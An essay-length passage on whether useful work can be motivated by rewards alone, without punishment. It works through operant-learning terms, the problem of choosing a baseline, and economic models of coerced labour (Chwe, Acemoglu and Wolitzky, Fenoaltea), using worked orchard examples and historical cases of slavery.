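# Whether productive labour by sentient minds can be driven by rewards rather than punishments

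## What the question asks

There are two broad ways to get a being that can feel to work. Rewards make it better off when it works, and punishments make it worse off when it does not. Most workplaces use both, and much of the writing on the subject is about which gets the work done at the lower cost. A less common question is how much work rewards alone could motivate.

The question asks how much of the world's useful work somebody could get by rewarding workers and never punishing them. Suppose a foreman offers an apple picker ten dollars on top of his wage for filling forty crates, and the picker fills them and gets the money. The next day, a different foreman demands forty crates, gets thirty, and beats him. The day after that, the picker fills forty again.

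"Useful work" has a broad meaning here. *Work Incentives in Historical Perspective*, by Van der Linden and Lucassen, follows the social scientists Chris and Charles Tilly in defining work as any human effort that adds use value to goods or services. This includes cooking and housecleaning as well as paid jobs. If we drop the word "human", it also includes the labour of a plough horse.

Slave owners had practical reasons to ask the question early. In Xenophon's *Economics*, a Greek dialogue of the fourth century BC on running an estate, Socrates remarks that slaves need good hopes even more than free men do. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), thought that only violence could make a slave do more work than was needed to cover his keep. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reopened the matter for economic historians in 1974 with *Time on the Cross*, a book on American slavery. *The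 Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci 2013), a law and economics paper, treats slave societies as one application of a general theory of incentives. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), by the philosopher Bostrom, is about whether hypothetical digital workers would enjoy their work or suffer from it.

### Four kinds of consequence

The most exact vocabulary comes from the psychology of operant learning, which is learning from the consequences of one's actions. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a review of research on dogs, gives the standard definitions. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely in future, and punishment is one that makes it less likely. "Positive" means only that the consequence adds something, and "negative" only that it takes something away, whether or not the method is kind.

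| | Something pleasant | Something unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| The foreman adds it | Positive reinforcement: he pays a bonus for full crates, and the picker fills more of them | Positive punishment: he hits the picker for sitting down, and the picker sits down less |
| The foreman takes it away | Negative punishment: he docks a dollar for every bruised apple, and the picker bruises fewer | Negative reinforcement: he stops shouting once the picker speeds up, and the picker speeds up sooner next time |

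The "stick" of everyday speech can involve both punishment and negative reinforcement, even in a single beating. If a foreman beats a man on Tuesday for picking slowly, he punishes slow picking. If the man then picks fast on Wednesday to avoid another beating, escaping it negatively reinforces the fast picking.

Taking away something pleasant is harder to classify. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* compared a puff of air with the loss of an expected reward. The puff clearly punished the action that led to it, but the learning model fitted better when it treated the missing reward as reinforcing "doing nothing". If that carries over to workplaces, a foreman who withholds pay for bad picking may be teaching the worker not to pick at all.

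Psychologists also disagree about whether the distinction between adding and removing is real. An employer who lights a stove in a freezing shed could be said to add warmth or to remove cold, and it is hard to say what fact would decide between the two descriptions. Jack Michael proposed in 1975 that the field abandon the distinction between positive and negative reinforcement, and Alan Baron and Mark Galizio argued for this again thirty years later. Sidman (2006), in *The Distinction Between Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, was puzzled by both papers and could not tell whether the proposal was a change of terminology or something more fundamental. The table is still useful for sorting examples, but it is a poor basis for any large claim about which methods are humane.

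### Pay, loyalty and force

Historians of labour sort the same material differently. Van der Linden and Lucassen use the Tillys' division into compensation ("the offer of contingent rewards"), coercion ("threats to inflict harm") and commitment ("the invocation of solidarity"). Compensation and coercion are close to the carrot and the stick, but commitment does not fit obviously into the table. A picker may work hard to fill forty crates because his village needs the harvest, even though no foreman has given him anything or taken anything from him.

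The Tillys thought that the three soon mix. A promise of fair pay for fair work implies that the idle worker will lose his job. Telling someone that good work brings honour to the family implies that the parents will hear about bad work. Employers and states also shift from one to another as circumstances change. Van der Linden and Lucassen point out that when there is too little to pay people with, keeping up production requires more commitment or coercion, and wartime is their extreme case. Someone who gives up punishment therefore does not have to replace all of it with bonuses, because loyalty can motivate some of the work, provided that it isn't really fear of disgrace.

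### Behaviour, feeling and refusal

Three things are easily confused: what changes a worker's behaviour, what the worker feels, and whether the worker could have refused. Knowing one of them is often not enough to infer the others.

*Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* compared volunteers who could gain something, volunteers who could only avoid something bad, and volunteers who faced both prospects. All three groups performed equally well, but acting only to avoid a loss felt different from acting with some chance of a reward, even when the threat of a loss was also present. This is one experiment, and a laboratory task is very different from a working life, but it shows that people who perform equally well can feel differently while doing so, which an employer who looked only at output would miss.

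The name of a method is also an unreliable guide to how it feels. *Negative effects of positive reinforcement* (2003) calls the usual preference for positive methods a crude test of whether a procedure is desirable, since experiments find that positive reinforcement can also have aversive functions. Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026), in *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, describe a tiger at Copenhagen Zoo that behaved aggressively towards a keeper. Staff tried giving it food. The tiger ate but kept its eyes fixed on the person, who came closer whenever it settled. This counted as positive reinforcement, but Pedersen judged that it also punished the tiger for being calm. The two trainers propose letting an animal earn distance from the thing it fears, which is negative reinforcement by definition. They argue that this can leave the animal better off under the right conditions.

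An old philosophical theory encourages the confusion by holding that pleasure and pain are the only things anyone ultimately pursues or avoids. On this theory, whatever motivates a worker must do so through how it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) reports that such views were prominent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and that most twentieth-century thinkers rejected them. Contemporary science has restored some of pleasure's importance, but has also found that its connection with motivation varies more than the theory implies. A worker may therefore be strongly motivated without enjoying himself.

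Whether a worker can refuse the work is a separate question from whether rewards or punishments drive him. A worker's outside option is how well off he would be if he left or turned the work down. Coercion is force or threat that makes someone accept work, or terms of work, that he would otherwise refuse. Van der Linden and Lucassen place labour on a continuum that runs from chattel slavery through camp labour, serfdom, indenture and wage work that people cannot quit, to wage work in which they change jobs often. Rewards are used along the whole continuum. In Xenophon, the landowner Ischomachus explains that he gets slaves to obey by giving them food they crave and by praising the ambitious ones. These rewards were real, but the slaves could not leave. At the other end, a free man may sign up for a job with heavy fines because the pay is good.

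De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci state that their theory assumes the worker cannot leave, as when a citizen cannot leave the country or a slave cannot escape. They warn that some results may change for an ordinary employee. Employees can quit, so an employer who relies on punishment usually has to offer them something to take the job.

### A threat and a blow

Suppose an orchard worker fills his forty crates on Wednesday, without being hit, because he knows about a beating on Tuesday. If he keeps filling them, the foreman may never hit anyone again. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci regard this as a basic difference between punishments and rewards. A reward that works has to be paid, which uses up the money, whereas a threat that works is not carried out and can be made again the next day.

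This makes punishment hard to count. A visitor who came to the orchard a month later and asked for the number of beatings would hear "none", just as he would at an orchard that had never used a stick. To tell the two apart, he would have to ask what the pickers expect to happen if they slow down.

The question also covers what it is like to live with the expectation of punishment. This need not be terrible, since most drivers keep to the speed limit without much dread of the fine. But a worker who thinks about the foreman's fists all day has a bad day even if he is never hit, and a theory that counts only beatings will miss that. So a workplace runs on reward alone only if it has no threats or beatings.

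### The baseline

Ischomachus, who has to provide his workers' clothes and shoes, also has some made better than others so that he can give the better ones to the good workers. Whether this rewards the good workers or punishes the bad ones depends on which quality counts as normal.

A reward makes the worker better off than a stated baseline, and someone gives it because the worker did the work. A punishment makes the worker worse off than the baseline, and someone imposes it because the worker did not do the work. Changing the baseline can turn one into the other.

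De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci illustrate this with a building contract that sets a price of $100 and a penalty of $9 for finishing late. The same contract could instead set a price of $91 and a bonus of $9 for finishing on time. Under both versions, the builder gets $100 for finishing on time and $91 for finishing late. Some writers conclude from examples like this that the difference between carrots and sticks is only framing.

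The two economists disagree, and their reason is that supervisors don't see everything. Suppose the client can check only one job in ten. To keep the same incentive on average, the $9 has to become $90, and the payments now look like this:

| | Builder finishes on time | Builder finishes late |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty contract ($100, less $90 if the client catches him late) | $100 | $100 if nobody checks, $10 if somebody does |
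| Bonus contract ($91, plus $90 if the client sees him finish on time) | $91 if nobody checks, $181 if somebody does | $91 |

On average the punctual builder still gets $100 and the late one $91. But the late builder bears the risk under the penalty, and the punctual one bears it under the bonus. The economists draw a test from this, based on what a worker gets when nobody checks him. The scheme is a carrot if he gets the same as a shirker and a stick if he gets the same as someone who complied.

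The test works well for identifying the form of a scheme, but it can't show whether $91 is a decent price or one too low to live on, which may matter more to the worker.

### Three hard cases

A wage paid to someone who would otherwise go hungry is plainly a reward compared with having no job, but it looks more like a threat compared with having enough to eat, since the worker starves if he stops. Van der Linden and Lucassen class hunger as an "autonomous" incentive, one that existed before any employer did, which suggests dividing the cases by whether the employer caused the worker's need. An employer who finds a hungry man and pays him has made him better off, but it is not obvious that this is true of an employer who fenced off the man's land before offering him a job. Sometimes a third party creates the need. The British in Southern Africa taxed huts, and people who needed money for the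 tax went to work in mines and on farms and plantations. A mine owner could truthfully say that he only ever paid wages, because the coercion came from the tax.

An employer can also pay a bonus in advance and take it back if the work is poor. This is a reward the worker may fail to keep if we compare it with what he had before the payment, and a fine if we compare it with what he had afterwards. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci call it an "annullable carrot" and describe it as a threat to take back the bonus. They call it a carrot because the worker gets the money unless someone catches him shirking. By their own test, though, it works like a stick, because a worker whom nobody checks keeps the bonus just as a good worker does. A wage above the market rate works in a similar way when the employer sacks anyone he catches idling. Whether the worker experiences the arrangement as a reward or a fine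 probably depends on how soon he comes to think of the money as his.

The last case is a prisoner who earns a day off his sentence for a day's work, as in some labour camps. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci list sentence reductions among rewards when the authorities trade them for information about crimes, and if the baseline is the sentence that the court passed, the day off is a reward too. The test gives the same result, since a prisoner whose work nobody records serves the full term. But if the baseline is freedom, the prison is only giving back part of what the state took, which the four-way table classes as negative reinforcement. Judges can also manipulate the baseline. If they know that prisoners can work off a third of their time, they can pass sentences 50% longer, so that a prisoner has to work to get back to the term he would otherwise have served.

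None of the three can be correctly labelled a reward or a punishment without a baseline. If the baseline is low enough, everything counts as a reward. An owner who claims the right to kill his slaves could describe each further day of life as a bonus. A high enough baseline makes every wage a partial confiscation. So the claim that reward alone could get most useful work done means very little until the person making it says what the reward is better than. Two baselines seem to me to avoid the worst of these tricks.

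Rewards and punishments can be distinguished using two baselines. One is the outside option the worker would have if the person who wants the work, and anyone acting for him, had not interfered with it. The other is the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. With either baseline, the person who wants the work cannot set the comparison to suit himself.

### Could and would

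The question is how much work *could* rest on reward, not what owners and employers would choose. An orchard owner may prefer the beating because it costs less than ten dollars. His preference reflects prices and doesn't show that reward fails, since the bonus on Monday filled forty crates. Much of the literature is about choice. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci ask which method a well-meaning lawmaker should pick to keep costs down, and Bostrom imagines investors who pick whatever state of mind in their workers earns the most. These arguments bear on what is possible only indirectly, by showing what each method costs and where it fails.

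The cost of the reward still matters, however. If the man would fill forty crates only for a bonus larger than the apples will sell for, a reward can get the apples picked, but no orchard could keep paying it. The question worth answering is therefore how much work rewards could get done without exceeding the value of that work.

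## The case that pain is the cheaper motive

Smith's claim that only violence could make a slave produce more than his own upkeep rests on the slave's inability to own property. A person who can own nothing, he wrote, has no interest except in eating as much and working as little as possible. Such a person would not keep anything he gained by extra work.

Smith still thought slave labour was the most expensive kind, even though it appears to cost only the slave's food and clothing. He thought it survived partly because people enjoy dominating others.

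The argument has a gap, because a slave who can't legally own land can still enjoy a better dinner. Ischomachus was handing out better food and shoes some two thousand years before Smith wrote. If an owner can reward a slave, violence is no longer the only method, and the choice depends on which method costs the owner less. The strongest case for punishment is that someone who is able to hurt his workers will often find this cheaper than paying them, even where paying them would work just as well.

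### Chwe's model

Chwe's *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990) put this case into a principal–agent model, in which one person (the principal) wants work from another (the agent) but can't see everything the agent does. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) says that some models of slavery from the 1970s had treated slaves as machines that turned payments and force into output. In a principal–agent model, by contrast, the worker decides how hard to work, so the employer has to give him a reason to do so.

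An orchard owner can see whether a picker has filled forty crates, but he can't see how hard the picker tried, and the harvest also depends on the trees. So the owner can reward or punish only the result. The picker will make an effort only if the owner makes success better for him than failure by enough to be worth the trouble.

If the picker had savings, the owner could create part of the gap with a fine, which would cost him nothing because he would keep the money. But the picker in the model has no wealth, so the owner can only pay him for success or hurt him for failure. Pain is a worse tool for the owner than a fine, because nobody gains what the picker loses, but it works on people who have nothing else to lose.

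The picker will take the job only if he finds the whole arrangement at least as good as his alternatives. So he will accept a job that comes with whippings only if the pay makes up for them or his alternatives are terrible. Chwe concluded that it can be rational for an employer to threaten pain, and that the pain falls on people who are poor in the sense of having bad alternatives. He thought this could explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers and not adult ones.

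### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Chwe's. Suppose that effort lowers the picker's well-being by 2 units, and that it costs the owner one dollar to raise it by one unit. The picker has a 0.8 chance of filling the crates if he tries and a 0.4 chance if he doesn't.

Trying therefore raises his chance of success by 0.4. For this to be worth 2 to him, success must leave him at least 2 / 0.4 = 5 better off than failure would.

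Now suppose the picker is a captive, so the owner needn't worry about him leaving. The owner can create the gap of 5 entirely with pay or entirely with pain. Let k be what it costs the owner to inflict one unit of pain.

| | Pay 5 for success | Hurt by 5 for failure |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens if the picker tries | 8 times in 10 | 2 times in 10 |
| Owner's expected cost | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 5 × k = k |
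| Picker's expected well-being, after the cost of effort | 4 − 2 = 2 | −1 − 2 = −3 |

Both schemes get the same effort from the picker. Punishment is cheaper for the owner as long as k is below 4, that is, as long as hurting the picker by one unit costs less than four times as much as making him one unit better off.

If effort succeeds with probability p, a gap of any size costs the owner p times the gap to create with pay and k(1 − p) times the gap to create with pain. Punishment is therefore cheaper when k is less than p/(1 − p). *Costly Rewards and Punishments* (Xu Lee, 2019) reaches an equivalent cutoff in a model where both methods cost the employer something.

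Punishment can be cheaper because an employer has to pay a reward whenever things go well but has to punish only when they go badly, and a worker who tries usually succeeds. If effort succeeds half the time, the cutoff is 1, and the employer should use whichever method is cheaper per unit. If it succeeds nineteen times in twenty, the cutoff is 19, so punishment is cheaper overall unless a unit of it costs more than 19 times as much as a unit of reward. If effort always succeeds, failure proves that the worker was idle, so a worker who tries is never punished and the threat costs nothing. This is the economy of threats that De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci described. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that in all standard models of this kind, an employer who could monitor perfectly would never punish anybody.

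### When the worker can leave

The captive ends up at −3, so he would leave if anything better were available. Now suppose he can leave for an outside option worth U to him. The owner still needs the gap of 5, but the picker's expected well-being must also be at least U.

If pain costs the owner nothing, the cheapest contract for any U between −3 and 2 gives the picker U + 3 for success and U − 2 for failure. The difference is always 5, and the picker ends up with exactly U.

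| Outside option (U) | Pay for success | Pain for failure | Expected pay | Expected pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

At U = 0 the picker expects 2.4 in pay, of which 2 makes up for his effort and 0.4 for the pain he expects. The owner therefore has to pay to use pain, and this gets more expensive as the picker's alternatives improve. Once U reaches 2, the owner uses no pain at all, even though inflicting it is still free. Xu Lee proves that the same contracts are cheapest for any k below the cutoff. When k is above it, the owner uses rewards alone, whatever the worker's alternatives.

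This suggests that the worst punishments should occur where people can't escape, and research on rebel armies gives some support. Beber and Blattman's *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion* uses a principal–agent model of child soldiering and finds that a rebel leader almost always does better by coercing children than by rewarding them. In the model, forced recruitment of children becomes more likely when punishment and supervision take few resources and the children have poor alternatives. Blattman's *The Economics of Child Soldiering* (2010) describes the evidence for the model's assumptions, mainly interviews and survey data from northern Uganda, where the Lord's Resistance Army kidnapped both children and adults. The group had no popular support, so it had little to lose by punishing people. Children were easier to mislead and disorient, which made them much less likely to escape.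 Adults had better alternatives and were almost never easy to coerce.

The two researchers also compared a random sample of African rebel groups and found a strong relationship between coercion and the use of child soldiers. Blattman warned that those data are hard to trust. By his account, children also differ from adults both in how easily they are misled and in where else they could go, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outside options.

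### Making the alternatives worse

Chwe's employer takes the worker's alternatives as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky thought this left out coercion's main effect, which is to make those alternatives worse. In their model, the employer can spend money on "guns", a term that covers armed guards, confiscated identity papers, threats against a worker's family, and courts that favour employers. A worker who refuses the job gets his outside option minus whatever harm the guns can do to him.

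In the model, an employer meets a worker, chooses how many guns to buy, and then offers a contract that sets a wage and a punishment for each result. The worker accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he chooses how hard to work, and then both see whether the project succeeded.

The orchard example shows why an owner might spend money to worsen a picker's outside option. When that option is worth 2, the owner has to pay the picker an expected 4. If he spends enough on guards to lower it to −3, he can pay nothing and threaten a beating of 5 instead. He comes out ahead if the guards cost less than the 4 he saves in pay.

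Each unit of guns lets the owner cut the pay for success by one unit. He pays only when the picker succeeds, which happens 80% of the time, so each unit of guns saves him 0.8 on average. If the picker succeeded only half the time, each unit would save 0.5. The central mechanism in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's paper is that the harder people work, the more often the employer has to pay them, and the more he gains from force that lets him pay less. Coercion and effort therefore rise together. An employer keeps adding guns until the last unit costs as much as it is expected to save.

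One consequence is that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, who has less use for his effort and so spends less on forcing it. In ordinary labour markets, workers tend to do better at more productive firms, which usually share some of their gains. The same logic implies that a market in slaves makes slaves worse off, because it moves them to the owners who can profit most from driving them. It also implies that high pay is poor evidence of good treatment, since under some conditions the employers who use the most force also pay the most for success.

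The model also implies that an employer buys fewer guns when his workers have better alternatives, even though there is more to take away. These workers are more expensive to motivate, so he settles for less effort. They then succeed less often, and each unit of force saves him less money. Improving a coerced worker's outside option by one unit therefore helps the worker by more than one unit, because it also reduces the coercion.

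Acemoglu and Wolitzky applied this to an old dispute about serfdom. Serfdom declined in Western Europe after plague and other disasters reduced the population and made labour scarce, but it grew harsher in Eastern Europe when the population fell there. In their model, scarce labour has two opposite effects. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort more valuable and encourages force, but it also improves the alternatives for anyone who escapes, which discourages force. They suggest that the second effect may have been stronger in the West, and that the first was stronger in the East because Western buyers wanted Eastern crops and there were few strong towns to run to. This interpretation fits the model but does not test it.

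Bad alternatives also play different roles in the two models. In Chwe's, they are a misfortune that explains who gets hurt, while in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, employers partly create them. An employer can also worsen the alternatives of other employers' workers, since someone who escapes from one estate may be caught by the next. This is why the baseline set out earlier is the outside option before anyone interfered with it.

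### What the arithmetic leaves out

The simplest objection is that punishment costs more than the rule p/(1 − p) implies. The rule includes only the cost of the beating, but the owner also needs guards to watch the pickers and catch the ones who run. If hurting the picker costs 2 per unit and the guards cost another 3 for each picker, punishment costs 5 in total and the owner would do better to pay the bonus.

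A defender of the view can reply that the employer often doesn't pay for the guards. Blattman, writing about research on forced labour from New World plantations to British industry, describes people who controlled the government and used its power to worsen workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that producers in the American South relied on law enforcement and the courts both before and after the Civil War. The reply seems right about history, but it concedes that when taxpayers subsidise the pain, it is cheap only for the employer.

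A related difficulty is that a threat with a low expected cost can still be expensive to carry out. Suppose that k is 3. The expected cost of punishment is then 3, compared with 4 for the bonus. But when the picker fails, the beating costs the owner 15, and the day's apples are already lost, so he would save money by not carrying it out. Xu Lee studies this problem in a second model, where an employer who can't commit in advance deals with the same worker repeatedly. The employer carries out the punishment only if the future effort it protects is worth more than it costs, and workers don't believe threats that fail this test. Bonuses have the same problem, because the owner would also save money by not paying one once the crates are full. When workers wouldn't believe a large threat or a large bonus on its own, the cheapest scheme they will believe may combine smaller versions of both. If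 k is low, though, the owner has little reason to back out of the punishment, and the case for pain still holds.

Neither Acemoglu and Wolitzky nor Xu Lee accounts for how injury from a beating affects the worker's output the next day. The lost work can be counted as part of k. If a beating of 5 units costs the owner ten dollars' worth of picking while the man recovers, this adds 2 to k, and punishment may still be cheaper. If it costs twenty-five dollars, k is at least 5 and the bonus is cheaper. So the argument can still hold when punishment injures workers, but injury limits how severe the punishment can be. This also suggests that pain will look cheapest to employers who can easily replace the people they injure. A commander who can kidnap another child loses much less by crippling one than a slaveholder loses by crippling a slave he paid for.

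The usual reason for expecting sabotage is that people who are beaten get angry. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a reason that would apply even to a worker who felt no anger. In their model, an employer coerces workers more when they are more productive for him, so a worker has an incentive to be less productive, to avoid learning skills that only this employer can use, and even to damage the employer's equipment. He also has an incentive to learn anything that would help him elsewhere.

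The employer can respond by supplying the tools and training himself, choosing those that raise output more than they improve the worker's prospects elsewhere. He can also use force only for jobs that need little except exertion. This second response concedes that force does not suit other jobs, and it fits Fenoaltea's distinction in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* between work that needs effort and work that needs care.

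Workers can also run away, and the threat of punishment gives them more reason to do so once they have failed. Before the day's work, the captive expects to end up at −3, so he stays if escape is worth less than that. Once he has failed, his effort is already spent and he faces a beating of 5, so he will run if escape is worth more than −5. The guards must be good enough to hold him at that point, which is harder than getting him to start work. Similarly, a picker who freely agreed to a contract with an outside option of 0 faces a beating of 2 when he fails, and he will go home unless something holds him there. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a version of their model in which workers can leave at this stage. Their main results hold, provided that running away late doesn't expose the worker to more harm than running away early.

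Lawrimore, in *Coercive Incentives*, models American enslavers who had to decide how much to spend on rewards at the plantation and how much on pursuing people who fled. In the preliminary results, enslavers may do both, and rewards are highest when enslaved people flee, not when they stay. Under some conditions, protest by enslaved people makes plantations produce less when plantation farming becomes more profitable. The result is theoretical, but it shows that workers' ability to resist may considerably change how the costs of punishment and reward compare, because the cost of punishment has to include catching people who flee.

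Finally, the owner has to be able to recognise failure. Blaming people who succeeded is a more serious problem than missing some failures, because he can make up for missed failures by punishing the ones he notices more harshly. Suppose the foreman miscounts and reports one success in ten as a failure. A picker who tries now faces punishment with a chance of 0.28 instead of 0.2, and because trying protects him less, the threatened punishment also has to be harsher. The expected pain rises from 1 to about 1.6, while the expected cost of a bonus stays at 4. The cutoff for k therefore falls from 4 to about 2.6.

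Defenders of punishment can answer that many jobs produce results that are easy to count. Xu Lee argues that in low-skill work the outcome shows fairly clearly whether someone tried, and that this favours punishment. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* similarly finds that punishment suits jobs where monitoring mainly reveals failures, and reward suits jobs where it mainly reveals successes. Full crates of apples are among the easiest results to check, so the orchard example favours pain.

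### Profit and waste

A method can be cheaper for the employer and still lower total well-being. When the owner of the captive switches from the bonus to the beating, he saves 4 − k, and the picker's expected well-being falls by 5, from 2 to −3. Even if inflicting pain costs nothing (k = 0), the owner gains 1 less than the picker loses. The difference is the picker's pain, which has no matching gain for anyone else.

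Guards make the loss larger. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a unit of guns takes a full unit of well-being from the worker, whether the work succeeds or fails. The employer gets back only the pay he saves, which is less than a unit on average because he would have paid nothing after a failure, and he also has to buy the guns. From this they prove that coercion always lowers total welfare, even though it makes people work harder. They offer this as a correction to Fogel and Engerman, who had argued that slavery in the American South was productive and perhaps efficient. In the model, force can raise output per worker, but this does not make it efficient.

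Owners who can use force at little expense can also make people do work that isn't worth doing. Suppose that a full set of crates is worth only 4. Effort then adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the expected value of the harvest, but the burden on the picker is 2, so it would be better for him to rest. An owner who has to pay for effort will let him rest, but one who can inflict pain for free will make him work, because the owner gets the 1.6 and the picker bears the 2.

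Coercion looks better in Chwe's model, where, according to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, it typically increases efficiency. To see how in the orchard, suppose full crates are worth 8 and the picker's outside option is 0. If the owner uses only rewards, he expects 6.4 from the crates and pays 4, which leaves him 2.4. He would do better to pay nothing and let the picker idle, since the crates still get filled four times in ten, which earns him 3.2. If he can also threaten pain at no cost, he pays an expected 2.4 and keeps 4. That is 0.8 more than he gets with an idle picker, and the picker gets 0 either way, so the threat produces useful work without making anyone worse off on average.

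This is the strongest welfare argument for punishment, and it depends on the picker having a real choice at the start. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a different verdict because they ask what happens when the employer worsens the worker's alternatives. Their definition of non-coercive labour still allows punishments in a contract that the worker accepted without a threat of force. The two results are therefore compatible, although a worker who agrees to be beaten because his only alternative is hunger has little choice.

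Even in this favourable case, the owner could have paid for the work. The bonus would have left him with 2.4, but he turned it down because he could make 3.2 by letting the picker idle. The picker needs a bonus of 5 for each success, so whenever a success is worth more than that, the owner can pay the bonus and keep the rest. If a success is worth less than 5, effort adds less than 2 to the value of the harvest and costs the picker 2, so it isn't worth making. In this model, then, the owner can use rewards to get all the effort that is worth its cost to the worker, provided that what remains covers his other expenses. The threat of pain adds work that owners would rather not pay for, and work that adds less value than it costs the worker.

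## The case that the best incentive depends on the task

Fenoaltea, an economic historian, thought frightened people work differently from hopeful ones, so he doubted that a bonus and a beating are interchangeable. The arithmetic so far has assumed that they are. If each leaves the picker 5 better off for succeeding than for failing, he is assumed to try equally hard under either, and the owner chooses the cheaper one.

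### Effort and care

His 1984 theory assumes that pain gets more effort but less care out of a worker than ordinary rewards do, and that jobs differ in how much they need of each. Digging a ditch takes mostly effort, since a careless digger does little harm, while pruning a vine takes mostly care, because a few bad cuts can ruin years of growth. As a rough rule, work on bare land needs effort, and work with expensive equipment, trees or training needs care.

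The claim about pain comes from psychology. Fear raises arousal, which improves performance up to a point, but that point comes sooner on complicated tasks than on simple ones. Anger similarly helps with physical work but not with mental work. As an extreme case, Fenoaltea quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who reported that battle is so stressful that at most a quarter of men under attack manage to fire their rifles. Battle is much more frightening than an overseer, so we can infer little from this about how badly a whip would affect a pruner.

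Beaten workers also bear grudges, and a resentful worker can do more damage in some jobs than in others. A pruner can kill a row of vines and blame the frost, whereas a digger can do little harm to a ditch.

Somebody also has to administer pain, so Fenoaltea treats pain and supervision as one package and compares it with ordinary rewards. An overseer beside a ditch can watch twenty men at once and see who has stopped digging. In a vineyard he would have to inspect every cut and know as much about pruning as the men did. An owner who promises the pruner a share of a good vintage can leave him unsupervised for most of the winter.

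Suppose the worker is an enslaved potter instead of an apple picker. As before, a bonus costs the owner an expected 4, and the potter succeeds 8 times in 10. Threatening him with pain costs the owner nothing, but fear reduces his success rate to 5 in 10. If a good kiln load is worth 20, the owner earns 16 − 4 = 12 with the bonus and 10 with the threat, so the bonus is more profitable. If the load is worth only 10, he earns 4 with the bonus and 5 with the threat, so the threat is more profitable. The more valuable the load, the more the owner loses from the failures that fear causes.

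### Cotton, vines and silver

Fenoaltea made a similar comparison between the American South and Roman Italy. In 1860 a slave in the South worked with about $600 of assets, most of it land. Fenoaltea estimated that carelessness or malice could damage only about $200 of this, a quarter of the price of an average slave. In Roman Italy, establishing a vineyard cost about 2,000 sesterces per iugerum (roughly a quarter of a hectare). An ordinary slave cost about the same and could tend five iugera. Even if each worker had four dependants, the vines were worth about as much per slave as the slave himself. The Roman owner therefore had about four times as much to lose from bad work as the Southern owner, relative to the price of a slave.

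Fenoaltea used this to explain why gang slavery flourished on New World plantations but gave way to other arrangements in Italy. Even a vineyard needs some digging, and he suggested that an owner might do better to hire an outside gang for it, since he would lose his own slaves' good will by driving them.

Mining shows the same division within a single industry. At Potosí, the great silver mine of Spanish America, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Slave miners in the Colombian Chocó won their freedom unusually often, and Fenoaltea reconciled this with the theory by counting their work, washing gold out of loose deposits, as careful. Rowing a galley took skill as well as strength when the oars were arranged in the best way. These interpretations are plausible, but they show a weakness in the theory, since someone can decide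 how much care a job needs after seeing how its workers were treated.

The theory also covers free workers. An employer may not whip a free day labourer but can frighten him with dismissal, especially if many others want the job. Fenoaltea thought the theory could explain why large estates in medieval England and modern Italy used supervised wage labour when workers were plentiful. Large estates came under pressure to break up when labour became scarce, after the Black Death in England and after the First World War in Italy.

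In early British factories, some employers beat only the younger children. Chwe argued that children were beaten because they had poor alternatives. Fenoaltea agreed that they had little freedom to refuse, but added that their ill will could do little damage. The children's hours were also so long that nobody can have expected sustained care in their work.

The mill owner Robert Owen banned the beating of children and still made high profits. A missionary society tried to run the Codrington plantations in Barbados on affection and mutual obligation, and failed. In 1827, overseers there still drove people in the fields with whips. Fenoaltea would expect these results if spinning needs more care than cutting cane. However, Owen's workers were free and those at Codrington were slaves, so the task was far from the only difference.

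### Bad luck or bad work

Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, who had worked out the test for carrots and sticks with De Geest, offered a different explanation in *Slavery and Information* (2013). It is based on how much a master can learn about whether the slave tried, and it needs no assumption about how fear affects people.

Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, had already made the argument informally, using the example of a *vilicus*, a slave who managed a Roman farm. If the harvest fails, the manager can blame bad luck, and his master can't easily prove otherwise. Beating him will make him resentful, and he will probably cause more losses that he can blame on luck. A manager who gets a share of good harvests will work to produce them. An ordinary field hand can't use the same excuse, because an overseer can see at once that he is slacking. Temin adds that field hands usually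 work in groups, which makes it hard to design a reward for any one of them.

The orchard example shows the logic, again with illustrative numbers rather than Dari-Mattiacci's. Suppose the owner sends a slave to a distant port to find a buyer for the apples. If the slave tries, he has a 0.3 chance of finding one, and if he spends the week in a tavern he has a 0.1 chance. Trying lowers his welfare by 2, as picking did. The owner sees only whether the slave comes back with a buyer.

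| | Filling crates | Finding a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the slave tries | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success if he doesn't | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gap between success and failure that makes trying worthwhile | 2 / 0.4 = 5 | 2 / 0.2 = 10 |
| Expected cost of a bonus | 4 | 3 |
| Expected pain under a threat | 1 | 7 |
| Cost per unit of pain at which the methods break even | 4 | 0.43 |
| Slave's expected well-being under a threat | −3 | −9 |

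Punishing failure hurts two honest workers in ten on the easy job and seven in ten on the hard one. By the p/(1 − p) rule, the break-even cost of pain falls from 4 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. On the hard job, punishment is therefore the cheaper method only if hurting the slave by one unit costs the owner less than about 43% as much as making the slave one unit better off.

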